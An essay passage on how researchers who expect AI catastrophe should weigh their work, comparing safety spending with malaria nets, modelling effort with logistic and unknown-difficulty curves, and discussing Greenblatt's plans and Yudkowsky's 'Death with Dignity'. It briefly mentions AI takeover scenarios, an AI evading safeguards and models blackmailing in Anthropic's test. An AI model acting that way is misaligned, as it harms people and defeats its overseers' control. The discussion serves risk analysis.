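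Wilkinson defends this without assuming expected value theory. His simplest argument begins with one life saved for certain. Saving ten billion lives with probability 0.999999 seems better. Saving a vastly larger number with probability 0.999999² seems better again, and each further step slightly lowers the probability and enormously increases the number of lives. After about 14 million steps, the chance of saving anybody is below one in a million. If each step is an improvement, and "better than" carries over from step to step, then the last gamble is better than the certain rescue. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say that at some point no increase in the payoff, however large, makes up for losing 0.0001% of the remaining probability.

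Wilkinson admits that some people will gladly say so, but he thinks they then face worse problems. If they hold that extra value counts for less and less as the total grows, so that no payoff can be large enough to make up for a tiny probability, then how much a rescued life counts will depend on how much value the world already contains. A donor might have to find out how well the ancient Egyptians lived before choosing a charity.

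Bradley Monton, a philosopher whose objection Wilkinson discusses, argues that life is too short for maximizing expected value to be a good policy when the odds are tiny. The usual case for the rule is that it works out well over many repeated choices, but a person who takes one-in-a-billion gambles will die long before any of them succeeds. Wilkinson accepts that this has some force when people are choosing for themselves. He replies that when the aim is to make the world better, countless people are taking such gambles, so even the least likely will eventually succeed.

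That reply works less well for AI. Gambles average out when they are independent, but everyone who works on AI safety is betting on whether humanity survives, which will be settled only once. Researchers can still pool their efforts and ask whether together they have a reasonable chance of changing the outcome, which brings the argument back to Yudkowsky's distinction.

Accepting fanaticism also has a drawback, since it can lead to accepting Pascal's wager. In *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager*, a defender of the view says they would accept the wager when the stakes are moral and not just their own. The researcher at 1% doesn't have to go that far, since 1% is well above any probability that philosophers want to ignore, but a 1% chance may still feel like zero. Wilkinson cites one experiment in which many people rated an operation with a 1% chance of permanent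 harm as no worse than one with no risk, and another in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss.

### If the outcome is already settled

Soares once had to defend working on AI safety at odds of survival far below 1%. The question came up in a 2024 argument about whether surviving humans elsewhere in a quantum multiverse might pay to rescue people like us. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, chance events split the world into branches. Soares suggested that if our branch is doomed, far fewer than one in 2⁷⁵ (about 4 × 10²²) of the branches with the same people in them might survive. A critic asked why, in that case, he worked on AI safety instead of buying malaria nets.

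The critic argued that luck also affects what Soares does. Quantum events decades ago determined whether he was born, so if luck can't change humanity's chances by more than one part in 2⁷⁵, his whole existence can't either. Soares answered that he had meant luck over the next few years, and that over decades luck could replace much of the population with different people. The critic then considered a single year, in which illness, accident or scandal might stop someone like Soares from working, and calculated that a year of his work could cut the risk by at most about one part in 2⁶². The critic allowed that even this might be worthwhile if the stakes were astronomical. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, at 40 extra years each, a reduction of that size is worth about two seconds of life in total.

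Soares replied that the critic was mixing up two kinds of probability. He thinks the outcome is probably overdetermined, meaning that small strokes of luck would not change it, but he doesn't know which outcome it will be. Nor does he know how far argument can move the public, or how sensibly governments would respond if it did. Even in a fully deterministic universe, he argued, someone who didn't know whether their world would survive would have no reason to give up merely because the answer was fixed. He agreed that his choices matter in the worlds where survival depends on them, and said he is motivated by the worlds where Earth looks unsalvageable but isn't.

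A doctor can be in a similar position. A patient has an infection that is either resistant to the only available drug, in which case the patient will almost certainly die, or susceptible to it, in which case the drug will almost certainly work. The doctor thinks resistance is 98% likely but still gives the drug because of the 2% chance that the infection is susceptible.

The same weighting answers the critic. Suppose a researcher is 98% sure that the world is hopeless, and thinks that in the remaining 2% of worlds their career would raise the chance of survival by one in ten million. The overall gain is then two in a billion. Including the hopeless worlds divides the value of the work by 50, which is far less than 2⁷⁵. The critic's argument does work against someone who is nearly certain that people's actions make no difference in any world, but Soares doesn't hold that view.

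### Malaria nets or AI safety

AI safety work can be compared with the critic's suggestion of malaria nets without counting future generations. Suppose a charity can save a young child's life for $5,000, and the child would normally live another 60 years. This price is cautious, since Wilkinson quotes a 2019 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that the Against Malaria Foundation prevents the death of a child under five for every $3,710 donated.

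If there is a 95% chance that AI kills everyone in five years, a child saved by a bed net gains five years with probability 0.95 and 60 years with probability 0.05, or 7.75 years on average. Spending a billion dollars on nets saves 200,000 children and so adds 1.55 million years of life. Averting the catastrophe would give eight billion people about 40 extra years each, or 320 billion years. Safety work therefore matches the nets if a billion dollars raises the chance of survival by about 0.0005 percentage points (1.55 million divided by 320 billion), or one chance in 200,000.

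| Chance of catastrophe in five years | Expected years gained per child | Life-years bought by $1 billion | Gain in survival that safety work must achieve to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54.5 | 10.9 million | 0.0034 points |
| 50% | 32.5 | 6.5 million | 0.0020 points |
| 95% | 7.75 | 1.55 million | 0.0005 points |
| 99% | 5.55 | 1.11 million | 0.0003 points |

The more likely catastrophe is, the less safety work has to achieve to compete with global health work, because the catastrophe would also kill the children saved by bed nets. People who say that a doomed cause should give way to global health tend to forget this. If catastrophe came five years later, the nets would still have given those children five more years of life, so safety work would still have to achieve something to compete.

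By the table's figures, if the chance of catastrophe is 95%, the nets are the better choice for someone who counts only people now alive when a billion dollars of the best available safety work would raise humanity's chance of survival by less than 0.0005 percentage points. For the researcher who puts survival at 1%, the work would only have to raise that chance to about 1.0003%, which seems a modest effect for a billion dollars. But nobody has measured the effect of safety spending, while GiveWell can at least estimate the effect of a net. The risk of doing harm also matters. At a p(doom) of 95%, a billion-dollar programme with a 0.0020-point chance of averting catastrophe and a 0.0018-point chance of causing it would do less good than the nets.

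Similar arithmetic applies to the researcher who is thinking of quitting to be with family. Suppose staying in the job would completely ruin the last five years of their life. If they cared about everyone equally, the sacrifice would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of survival by more than one in 64 billion. If they valued a year of their own life a thousand times as much as a stranger's, the increase would have to be more than one in 64 million. A person can therefore reject Bensinger's view of the far future, value themselves far more than strangers, and still have reason to stay. They should leave if they think their own effect is smaller than that, or if they value their family so much more than strangers that even eight billion strangers don't outweigh them.

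### Making a lost future less bad

Someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain could also try to improve what happens after it. An AI takeover might lead to quick extinction or to suffering on a vast scale, for instance if the AI created enormous numbers of minds that could suffer. People who work on this call outcomes with suffering on that scale suffering risks, or s-risks.

Work to improve the futures in which humanity loses is more valuable when survival is less likely. If the chance of survival is p, an improvement worth d in those futures has an expected value of (1 − p) × d. That is 0.2d for someone who puts survival at 80% and 0.99d for someone who puts it at 1%. Work on the futures in which humanity survives becomes less valuable as the chance of survival falls.

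Suppose that one AI catastrophe in a thousand would produce a future as bad as a good future is good. For a researcher who puts the chance of survival at 1%, halving the risk of such a terrible future would do as much good as raising the chance of survival by about 0.05 percentage points. If they thought suffering on that scale mattered a hundred times as much as the same amount of happiness, halving the risk would do as much good as raising the chance of survival by between four and five percentage points.

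Whether people favor preventing extinction or improving the future if humanity survives depends partly on whether they think it good to create happy lives. A commenter in *Discussion Thread*, part of an EA Forum debate on existential choices, saw no value in bringing future beings into existence for their own sake. On that view, preventing extinction helps only the billions who would otherwise die. The commenter gave priority to improving the future because it could affect the welfare of an astronomical number of beings if humanity survives.

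Some people who put great weight on suffering doubt that preventing extinction is good, because survivors might spread through space and take suffering with them. They still have strong reasons not to work against people trying to prevent extinction. Sabotage invites retaliation, and the two sides can cooperate on alignment, which would also make it less likely that an uncontrolled AI fills the future with suffering.

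The weakness of this work is that the probabilities may again be tiny. People are trying to bring about very good futures, while the very worst ones require things to go wrong in quite specific ways. One such way is a near miss, in which an AI has almost the right goals and keeps people alive in conditions they would hate. If that is a real danger, a desperate last attempt at alignment could leave people worse off than no attempt.

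## How effort changes the chance of survival

For someone who expects AI to kill everyone within a few years, safety work can be as cost-effective as buying bed nets even if a billion dollars of it raises the chance of survival only very slightly. How much it raises that chance may depend on how likely survival already is. Many people who write about AI safety think that effort helps most when success and failure are about equally likely, and least when either is nearly certain. If they are right, a researcher who puts the chance of survival at 1% would expect to need far more work to raise it by a percentage point than one who puts it at 50%.

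### The logistic success curve

Suppose every unit of effort multiplies the odds of survival by the same factor. Log odds then rise in a straight line as effort grows, and the survival probability follows an S-shaped curve, the logistic success curve. Write x for total effort, p for the survival probability, and k for the amount that each unit of effort adds to the natural logarithm of the odds. Then

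ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + kx,

where a is the log odds with no effort at all. A small change in p changes the left-hand side by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much, so the slope of the curve is

dp/dx = k × p(1 − p).

A small amount of effort raises the chance of survival about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1%, because the effect is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0099 at 1%. A whole bit, which doubles the odds of survival, adds 16.7 percentage points at 50%, about 17 times the 0.98 points it adds at 1%. At 99% it adds only 0.5 points. The slope is the same at 1% and 99%, but a bit adds more at 1% because the curve gets steeper as the chance rises towards 50% and flatter as it rises towards 100%.

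For someone who starts at 1%, each bit therefore achieves more than the one before, until the chance of survival is above 50%.

| Bits added | Survival probability | Points gained from the latest bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | – |
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.98 |
| 2 | 3.9% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 7.5% | 3.6 |
| 4 | 13.9% | 6.4 |
| 5 | 24.4% | 10.5 |
| 6 | 39.3% | 14.8 |
| 7 | 56.4% | 17.1 |

A researcher who can supply one bit raises the chance of survival by about one point, but a group that can supply all seven raises it by 55, or nearly eight points per bit. If other people are going to supply six bits anyway, the researcher's own bit adds 17 points. So it matters which efforts by other people a p(doom) already takes into account. Soares's figure of at least 95%, for example, was conditional on current trends continuing. Someone who gives that figure but thinks governments might respond has a higher overall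 estimate of the chance of survival, and that estimate is the right starting point for measuring their own contribution.

Yudkowsky's 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* applies the curve to an imaginary drone company whose boss sees no need to think about security yet. Amber, an investor, asks Coral, a security expert, to give him a few tips, and argues that raising the chance of secure drones from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. Coral replies that hard work doesn't add ten percentage points like that. She puts the odds against success at 1,000,000:1 and thinks some very tactful advice might improve them to 200,000:1, which would still be a 0.0% chance of success when rounded to one decimal place. She would be more interested in a project with a 15% chance, because it might be possible to raise that to 30% or even 80%.

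Coral's advice multiplies the odds of success by five, a gain of 2.3 bits in log odds. That is a meaningful gain, enough to raise another project's chance of success from 15% to 47%. It helps Mr. Topaz little because his chance is so low to begin with.

Her rounding leaves out a rise of four in a million in the chance of success. That is trivial for a drone company, but it would save 32,000 lives in expectation if the project were humanity's survival. Coral can also tell Amber to put her effort into a different company, run by someone who understands security, but nobody can move to a different planet whose chance of survival is 15%.

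### Aiming at middling worlds

In his 2021 post *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris uses the curve to advise people on choosing projects. He supposes that nobody knows how hard alignment is, and that humanity's chance of success is a logistic function of progress minus difficulty. He thinks people should usually pick projects that help in worlds where p(doom) is 50%, rather than 1% or 99%, because progress changes the chance of success most there.

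This advice leads optimists to prepare for worlds worse than they expect, and pessimists to prepare for better ones. Shlegeris observes that many prominent alignment researchers put p(doom) well below 50% and, for roughly this reason, often study surprisingly bad scenarios. People who work on biological catastrophes often think the same way. A researcher who puts p(doom) at 5% and one who puts it at 95% could therefore work on the same project, each seeing it as preparation for an unlikely world.

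The same reasoning applies to policy. If ordinary market incentives are enough to make companies build safe AI, special regulation to prevent misalignment achieves little. If alignment is out of reach in the time available, moderate regulation fails too, and only a halt or something close to it would help. In the worlds between these extremes, alignment is hard, but a combination of research funding, liability law and more cautious companies could solve it. These can be called "affectable worlds", because people's choices make the most difference there. They can deserve most of the effort even if they are less than 50% likely. An estimate of how much effort a world deserves is its probability multiplied by the value of the best work in that world and by how feasible the work is.

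This argument is slightly circular. If we define affectable worlds as the ones where special effort is both necessary and likely to be enough, then special effort does the most good there. The definition doesn't show how probable such worlds are, and pessimists mainly claim that they are very improbable. The argument also treats a halt as nearly hopeless because coordination and enforcement are difficult. People who think a halt is more feasible than alignment will consider different worlds affectable.

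### Crowded and neglected worlds

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, liked Shlegeris's illustration but doubted that it justified focusing on worlds where p(doom) is 50% in particular. In a comment on the post, he wrote that if everyone else was working on the 50% worlds and nobody on the 90% ones, the next person should probably work on the 90% ones. He also thought the problem might be more tractable at a p(doom) of 10% than at 50%, which would favor the 10% world if both were equally neglected. Since p(1 − p) is 0.09 at 10% and 0.25 at 50%, a unit of effort would have to shift the log odds nearly three times as much at 10% to change the probability of survival equally. He added that many ideas, and most work on recruiting people and building organisations, help in every kind of world.

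The amount of effort already being made can matter more than the shape of the curve. Suppose the odds of survival are proportional to the total effort z, so that doubling the effort doubles the odds, which adds one bit. One more unit of effort then raises the probability of survival, p, by about p(1 − p)/z. The next unit therefore does more in a world with a 1% chance of survival than in one with a 50% chance if the first world has less than about a twenty-fifth of the second's effort.

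This matters for people who expect catastrophe because they expect AI to arrive soon. Suppose superintelligence comes early in one world, after 1,000 person-years of safety work, and the chance of survival is 1%. In another it comes late, after 10,000 person-years, and the chance is 50%. One more person-year raises the chance of survival by about one in 100,000 in the early world and one in 40,000 in the late one. The extra work still helps more in the late world, but by a factor of 2.5 instead of 25. Owen Cotton-Barratt reaches a related conclusion in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He expects extra work to have diminishing returns and more people to join later, so he recommends working early and on risks that might come early, other things being equal.

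In a comment collected in *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies*, Steinhardt put the chance of success at about 85%, mostly because people will probably do most of the things anyone can think of doing. If so, a newcomer adds little in a typical scenario, because someone else would have done the work. He thought work might therefore be most valuable if AI arrives unexpectedly soon, though he wasn't sure how much weight to give this idea.

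It is hard to establish whether funders neglect worlds where catastrophe is very likely. Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, appears to make most of its AI safety grants on the assumption that alignment is difficult but solvable with special effort, though this is only an impression. There seems to be no public breakdown of grants by how likely catastrophe would be in the worlds where each grant would help. Such a breakdown would be difficult to make, because a programme that trains new researchers, for example, might help in nearly all of those worlds.

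The formula gives a benchmark for neglect. Suppose a funder sees an 80% chance that humanity's probability of survival is 1% and a 20% chance that it is 50%, and can spend each dollar on only one of these worlds. The next dollar does equal good in both when the 1% world gets about 14% of the money. If the funder thinks the two worlds are equally likely, that share falls to about 4%. A funder could therefore spend very little on high-doom worlds without neglecting them.

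### When nobody knows which world it is

A researcher usually can't choose which possible world to help, so they have to consider what a project would do in each. Suppose humanity's chance of survival is either 1% or 50%, and a project adds one bit in either case, doubling the odds of survival. The gain in the chance of survival is 17 times as large in the 50% world, so the 1% world contributes more to the expected gain only if the researcher is more than about 94% confident that it is the real one.

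The threshold falls quickly if the project is better suited to the harder world. A project that adds three bits there and one in the easier world raises the chance of survival in the harder world from 1% to 7.5%, or 6.5 points. The harder world then accounts for more than half of the expected gain once credence in it exceeds about 72%.

| Credence in the 1% world | Expected gain from the 50% world, one bit | Expected gain from the 1% world, one bit | Expected gain from the 1% world, three bits |
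|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.3 points | 0.5 points | 3.2 points |
| 72% | 4.7 points | 0.7 points | 4.7 points |
| 90% | 1.7 points | 0.9 points | 5.8 points |
| 94% | 1.0 points | 0.9 points | 6.1 points |
| 98% | 0.3 points | 1.0 points | 6.3 points |

These thresholds correspond to an overall p(doom) of about 96% and 85%. At a p(doom) of 90%, someone who thinks we are in one of these two worlds should plan mainly for the better one if all projects add about one bit, and mainly for the worse one if they know of a project that would add three bits there. A halt might be such a project, since it could help even if nobody can solve the technical problem in time.

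The same calculation applies to Steinhardt's point about work that helps in every world. A general project might add half a bit in both worlds, while a specialised one adds a whole bit in the 50% world and nothing in the 1% world. The general project has the larger expected gain only if the credence in the 1% world is above about 95%. Helping in every world is an advantage, but for most people who aren't extreme pessimists, it isn't worth halving a project's effect in the better world.

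By the same method, the two researchers who both say "99% doom" should expect different gains from one bit. The first sees a 1% chance of survival in every plausible world, so one bit adds 0.98 percentage points. The second is 98% sure that the situation is hopeless and otherwise sees a 50% chance of survival. One bit then adds 16.7 points in only 2% of worlds, for an expected gain of 0.33 points, about a third as much.

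There is a general reason for the difference. For small amounts of effort, the expected gain is proportional to the average of p(1 − p) over the possible worlds, and

average of p(1 − p) = P(1 − P) − variance of p,

where P is the average survival probability. The more the worlds differ in how likely survival is, the less a small, equal improvement in log odds achieves. With an average of 1%, the product is 0.0099 if all worlds are alike and 0.005 in the coin-flip case. This may seem odd, since the advice to aim at middling worlds makes it sound as if having some of them is good news. They are good news only for someone whose other worlds stay the same. If the average has to stay at 1%, a few better worlds mean that all the others are worse.

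For the researcher who thinks every world has a 1% chance of survival, seven bits of progress would raise that chance to 56%. The researcher who thinks 98% of worlds are hopeless cannot raise the overall chance above 2% by working on the rest, and would need about 6.6 bits to match the other researcher's first bit. That researcher has a strong reason to check whether the hopeless worlds really are hopeless. If a halt, for example, gave those worlds a 1% chance, the overall chance would rise by 0.98 percentage points, about three times as much as from a bit of progress in the worlds where survival is a coin flip.

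### Whether the curve has the right shape

All these results assume that each unit of effort raises the log odds of survival by the same amount, and nothing about AI guarantees that. Whether the assumption holds depends partly on how the different ways to succeed combine.

Some plans work only if many things go right. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, a post on the EA Forum, examines a safety plan that Google published in April 2025 and considers it the best from any leading AI company. The post lists eight conditions and argues that the plan fails if any of them does not hold. If the conditions are independent and each is 56% likely to hold, the plan has a 1% chance of working. Making one condition certain raises that to only 1.8%. If the other seven were already certain, the same work would add 44 percentage points. In this case a pessimist does get less for the same effort, much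 as on the lower part of the logistic curve.

The effect is reversed for plans that offer several ways to succeed, which the post recommends, because a new route matters only if everything else fails. If the chance of survival is p, adding an independent route that works with probability r raises it by r(1 − p). A new route with a 1% chance of working adds 0.99 percentage points when survival stands at 1%, 0.5 points at 50%, and 0.01 points at 99%. So a researcher at 1% gains the most from opening a new route, though little from improving an existing one. Coral's best suggestion to Amber is to open a new route by trying to get a separate drone project started under someone who is good at security.

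This calculation assumes that the routes are independent. Many pessimists think that most routes would fail for the same reason, such as a lack of time or an AI clever enough to get round any safeguard. If they are right, another route adds much less than r(1 − p).

Uncertainty about the problem's difficulty also affects the shape of the curve. Cotton-Barratt's 2014 essay *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* gives a simple model of this. It covers one-off problems, like building an economical fusion reactor or settling a famous conjecture, where people don't know the difficulty even to the nearest factor of ten. In the model, people solve a problem of difficulty D completely once they have spent D resources on it, and have nothing before that. If D were known, the graph of success against effort would be a single step. Since it isn't, the chance of success after spending z is the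 probability that D is no larger than z. The logistic curve follows from one set of beliefs about D, and other beliefs produce other curves.

Cotton-Barratt suggests spreading belief evenly over orders of magnitude, from x, the least that could plausibly be enough, to y, the most that might be necessary. Then

chance of success by z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x),

and one more unit of effort adds 1/(z × ln(y/x)). Returns still fall as total effort grows, but they don't depend on the chance of success. If D could be anywhere from one unit to a million, every doubling of effort adds five percentage points, whether it takes the chance of success from 1% to 6% or from 50% to 55%. If this model is right, there is no special reason to aim at middling worlds.

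*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* explains that equal returns per doubling of resources are an assumption. People often estimate the value of work on a problem by multiplying its importance, its tractability and how neglected it is. With suitable definitions, that product gives the right marginal value for any returns curve, but it implies equal progress per doubling only if importance and tractability stay constant as resources grow. A reader of Cotton-Barratt's essay doubted that technical progress is all or nothing. The all-or-nothing assumption is more plausible for survival itself than for most research, though partial progress on alignment could still make a treaty easier or a takeover less harmful.

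On this model, a pessimist can arrive at a 1% chance of success in two ways. The first is to think that total effort before superintelligence will only just reach the range where the problem might be solvable. If difficulty is spread from one unit to a million, that means about 1.15 units of effort, and doubling it would add five percentage points. The second is to think there is a 98% chance that the problem is impossible, with the other 2% spread over the same range. Total effort of 1,000 units then also gives a 1% chance of success, but doubling it adds only 0.1 points. On the logistic curve, a doubling that adds one bit falls between these, adding 0.98 points.

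In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, also from 2014, Cotton-Barratt argues that the guess about difficulty usually matters less than people expect. If q is the chance of solving the problem by the time spending reaches y, and spending so far is z, then tractability is roughly q/ln(y/z). Because of the logarithm, if q is 50%, tractability is only six times higher when y is ten times z than when y is a million times z. For nuclear fusion, he assumed spending of $5 billion a year, a benefit of $1 trillion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending had grown a hundredfold. That came to about $22 of benefit for each extra dollar.

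He allows two exceptions. Tractability is far lower if the problem is probably impossible, like a perpetual motion machine, or if it clearly can't be solved soon, like sending people to other stars. Many pessimists believe something close to this about AI. Yampolskiy thinks indefinite control of a superintelligence is impossible, and MIRI thinks researchers are nowhere near solving alignment. Alignment also has a deadline, unlike the fusion example. Extra money for fusion is useful because it brings cheap energy sooner, and a solution ten years late is still very valuable, but an alignment solution that comes after a hostile superintelligence is worth nothing.

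The choice of curve also changes how much one person can expect to add. Suppose a field of 1,000 people has a 10% chance of averting catastrophe. Simple division gives each person one chance in 10,000. If the odds of success are proportional to the number of people, the next person adds about one in 11,000, so simple division is about right. If the 10% is instead spread evenly over the doublings from one person to 1,000, the next person adds only about one in 69,000, and simple division overstates their effect by a factor of about seven.

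### What could tell the curves apart

Humanity gets only one attempt, so nobody can measure how the chance of survival changes with effort, but there is some evidence from other fields. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) cites drug approvals, the fall in costs with experience, quality of life and the history of research as examples where benefits grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested.

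His theoretical case for this law assumes an area with many separate problems, whose difficulties range over several orders of magnitude and are unrelated to their benefits. Each doubling of resources then solves about as many problems as the last. He tested this on an imaginary field of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, with people working on all the unsolved ones at once. They had solved 16 problems after spending 200 units of resources, and 58 after 1,000. Over that range, the rate of return fell to about a quarter of its earlier level, compared with a fifth under the logarithmic law. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units it fell by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 under the law. The match was much better with 200 problems.

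This supports the law in the middle of a field's history, but Cotton-Barratt warns that it can break down near the beginning or the end. It also excludes fields where one discovery is worth far more than all the others, and alignment may be one. Survival is a single outcome, unlike the number of drugs approved, which adds up many successes. A field could publish useful results at a steady rate per doubling and still leave humanity's chance of survival almost unchanged until it made the last essential discovery.

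Measurements over a moderate range wouldn't settle the matter either. Between a 30% and a 70% chance of survival, the slope of the logistic curve varies only from 0.21 to 0.25, so the curve is hard to distinguish from a straight line. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* describes a similar difficulty. If some lines of research are many orders of magnitude more promising than others, progress eventually reaches a ceiling but looks much like logarithmic growth over a wide range of effort. The curves differ most near 0% and 100%, where there is least evidence, and the pessimists think humanity is near 0%.

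Safety tests on existing models are more promising, because researchers can repeat them. They could measure how often a model misbehaves after different amounts of safety training, and check whether each doubling of the training cuts the odds of misbehaviour by a constant factor or the rate by a constant number of percentage points. Anthropic's results on the blackmail test show how much the rate can change on one narrow problem. But even if one of these patterns fit the test results well, it would be only weak evidence about a superintelligence, which might fail in ways that no test of a weaker model can detect.

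One can find out how a pessimist thinks effort changes the chance of survival by asking how likely survival would be with more or less effort than they expect. Three people who all put the chance of survival at 1% could give very different answers.

| What the person believes | Half the effort | Expected effort | Twice the effort | Four times the effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling adds one bit | 0.5% | 1% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
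| Difficulty is spread evenly from one unit to a million, and effort has only just reached that range | 0% | 1% | 6.0% | 11.0% |
| The problem is 98% likely to be impossible, and otherwise its difficulty is spread evenly over that range | 0.9% | 1% | 1.1% | 1.2% |

If the second person's beliefs are right, doubling the field's effort would raise the chance of survival fifty times as much as it would if the third person's are right. Few people who publish a p(doom) also say how far extra effort would lower it, which would be more useful for deciding what to do than a more precise estimate.

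### What political will might be worth

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates the risk of AI takeover under five levels of political will, each with its own plan. In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled advance to more capable AI. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months on safety. Plan D relies on a small team that has little support and limited computing power inside its company, and in Plan E almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. He estimates the risk at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

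The odds of avoiding takeover are 1:3 under Plan E and about 13:1 under Plan A, a fortyfold improvement, or 5.3 bits (doublings of the odds). The same improvement, if it were available, would raise a 1% chance of survival to about 29%.

A pessimist has reasons to doubt that extra effort would help as much as Greenblatt's figures suggest. Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance of avoiding takeover even in the world with the least effort, so he must think the technical problem is much easier than someone who puts the chance at 1% does. Ten extra years help a lot if researchers already know roughly what to do with them, and much less if alignment needs ideas that nobody has had. His figures also describe whole situations, not the effect of effort alone. A world that manages to cooperate for ten years is probably better governed in other ways, so some of the 5.3 bits may come from whatever made cooperation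 possible.

Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into advancing Plans C and D. That fits the advice to aim at middling worlds, since these plans are for worlds with neither a major treaty nor a complete lack of interest. Under Plan E, though, he thinks the priority is to try to get out of that world by increasing political will.

Campaigning for political will may also be the better choice for a researcher who puts the chance of survival at 1%. Suppose they believe that a large shift in political will would raise that chance to 29% but almost certainly won't happen. A campaign that made the shift 3.5 percentage points more likely would then do as much for survival as one bit of technical progress (a doubling of the odds of survival) without the shift.

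## "Dying with dignity" and counting progress in log odds

For a researcher who puts the chance of survival at 1%, one bit of progress (a doubling of the odds) adds about one percentage point. At 0.001%, the same bit adds about a thousandth of a point, and nothing one person could do would visibly change the percentage. In April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay proposing that people in roughly that position measure their progress in bits instead of percentage points.

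### What the essay said

Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard. He concluded that, since survival was out of reach, people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity. He measured dignity in humanity's log odds of survival, so a project that doubles the odds earns one bit of dignity, even if the chance of survival rounds to 0% both before and after.

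Dignity in this sense means raising humanity's odds of survival and has little to do with composure. One question in the essay is whether dying with dignity means accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight. Yudkowsky said no, because giving up would not raise the odds. He wrote that humanity would live if enough people contributed enough bits, but told readers not to get their hopes up.

He had explained what the bits were for in a conversation that MIRI published in November 2021. He saw no way to avert catastrophe through hard work alone, and thought the remaining hope was a "miracle", a surprise showing that he was wrong about the problem in a good direction. Nobody can plan in detail for an unknown surprise, but people can build things that would be useful if one came. For example, he wanted a trustworthy group that could run large machine-learning experiments without publishing them.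 He thought the best preparation for a miracle was also to improve humanity's position on the mainline, the course of events he considered most likely.

In the essay, Yudkowsky also rejected the argument that lying about how much hope there is would be justified if it saved the world. He answered that such schemes don't save the world in real life, so the liar would give up their principles and get nothing for them. "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure," he wrote. He also thought people should speak openly about how bad things are, even if some who overhear them panic, because he expected open talk to be part of the reason the few surviving worlds make it.

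### How much of it was a joke

The essay appeared on 1 April under a title announcing "Death With Dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. Its last question is whether it is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" and then tells the relieved questioner to decide which world to live in by working out what is true, but many readers could not tell what he meant.

Bensinger clarified in a comment, which Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, that only the title and the answer to that last question were jokes. He said the rest was Yudkowsky's honest view, no more exaggerated than his essays usually are, although "0%" was not literal. Jeffrey Ladish wrote in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* that Yudkowsky had said nearly all of it on other days of the year.

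Bensinger also corrected some likely misunderstandings about MIRI. It had not given up on reducing the risk, and it did not require its staff to think in terms of dignity or share Yudkowsky's pessimism. In a survey Bensinger had run about a year earlier, the five MIRI researchers who responded put the risk from AI at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. The highest and lowest estimates are more than four and a half bits apart in log odds. MIRI's leaders did think success very unlikely, but this view was not new. In 2014 Soares reportedly gave only a 5% chance that anyone would program sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. He became more hopeful after a conference in Puerto Rico, then less so as the political situation got worse.

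MIRI's outlook later improved a little. Looking back on the year after ChatGPT's release, it saw a "glimmer of hope" in how policymakers had begun to discuss extinction, and in 2023 it shifted its strategy towards policy and public communication.

Some readers took the essay seriously and rejected its premise. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* says its publication was prompted by the essay, because the view that everyone is virtually certain to die soon seemed both wrong and very damaging if the community adopted it. The critique also disputes that Yudkowsky has an exceptionally good record of judgement about AI. That is a fair reason not to adopt his p(doom) on trust, but it doesn't settle what someone who has reached a similar figure independently should aim for.

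### A goal that moves

People who think none of their options has a decent chance of working often do nothing, even when one is clearly better than the rest. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* describes three ways to avoid this. They can change their psychology so that long odds no longer discourage them, which would be ideal but is very hard. They can convince themselves that some plan will probably work. Or they can do what Yudkowsky suggests and change their goal from humanity surviving to raising the log odds that it does. Survival is all or nothing, but log odds can rise by small amounts, so a researcher can make some progress towards the new goal this month.

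A substitute goal can lead people to choose worse actions than the original goal would. The post acknowledges this but treats a false belief as more dangerous, because people draw further conclusions from it. For example, researchers who talked themselves into trusting one safety technique would also misjudge which others were still needed.

Nobody can measure the bits. One defender of the essay argued that people can still often see which of two plans is more dignified, even when both appear to have a 0% chance of saving anyone. This defender preferred plans that resemble tidying up a program's code when you don't know where the bugs are. This approach works only if a person's sense of dignity follows the odds, and the word "dignity" doesn't help much with that. The defender admitted that it has to mean behaving sanely and caring about the outcome, but could easily be taken to mean not making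 a fuss.

### Agreeing about bits while disagreeing about doom

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed with most of the essay's factual claims and disliked most of its wording, but he liked the idea of measuring progress in log odds. He thought it would help people with very different views of the danger talk to each other.

Christiano imagined a breakthrough that gave researchers a practical way to understand an AI's knowledge of the world, even where that knowledge is alien to us. It might lower his own estimate of the risk from 20% to 10%, and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. Christiano would say the breakthrough had halved the risk, and Yudkowsky would say it had cut the risk by about 1%, even if they agreed entirely about how much of the problem it solved.

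| | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Risk before and after | 20% → 10% | 99% → 98% |
| Odds of survival before and after | 4:1 → 9:1 | 1:99 → 2:98 |
| Gain in bits | 1.17 | 1.01 |
| Gain in percentage points | 10 | 1 |
| Expected lives saved, out of eight billion | 800 million | 80 million |

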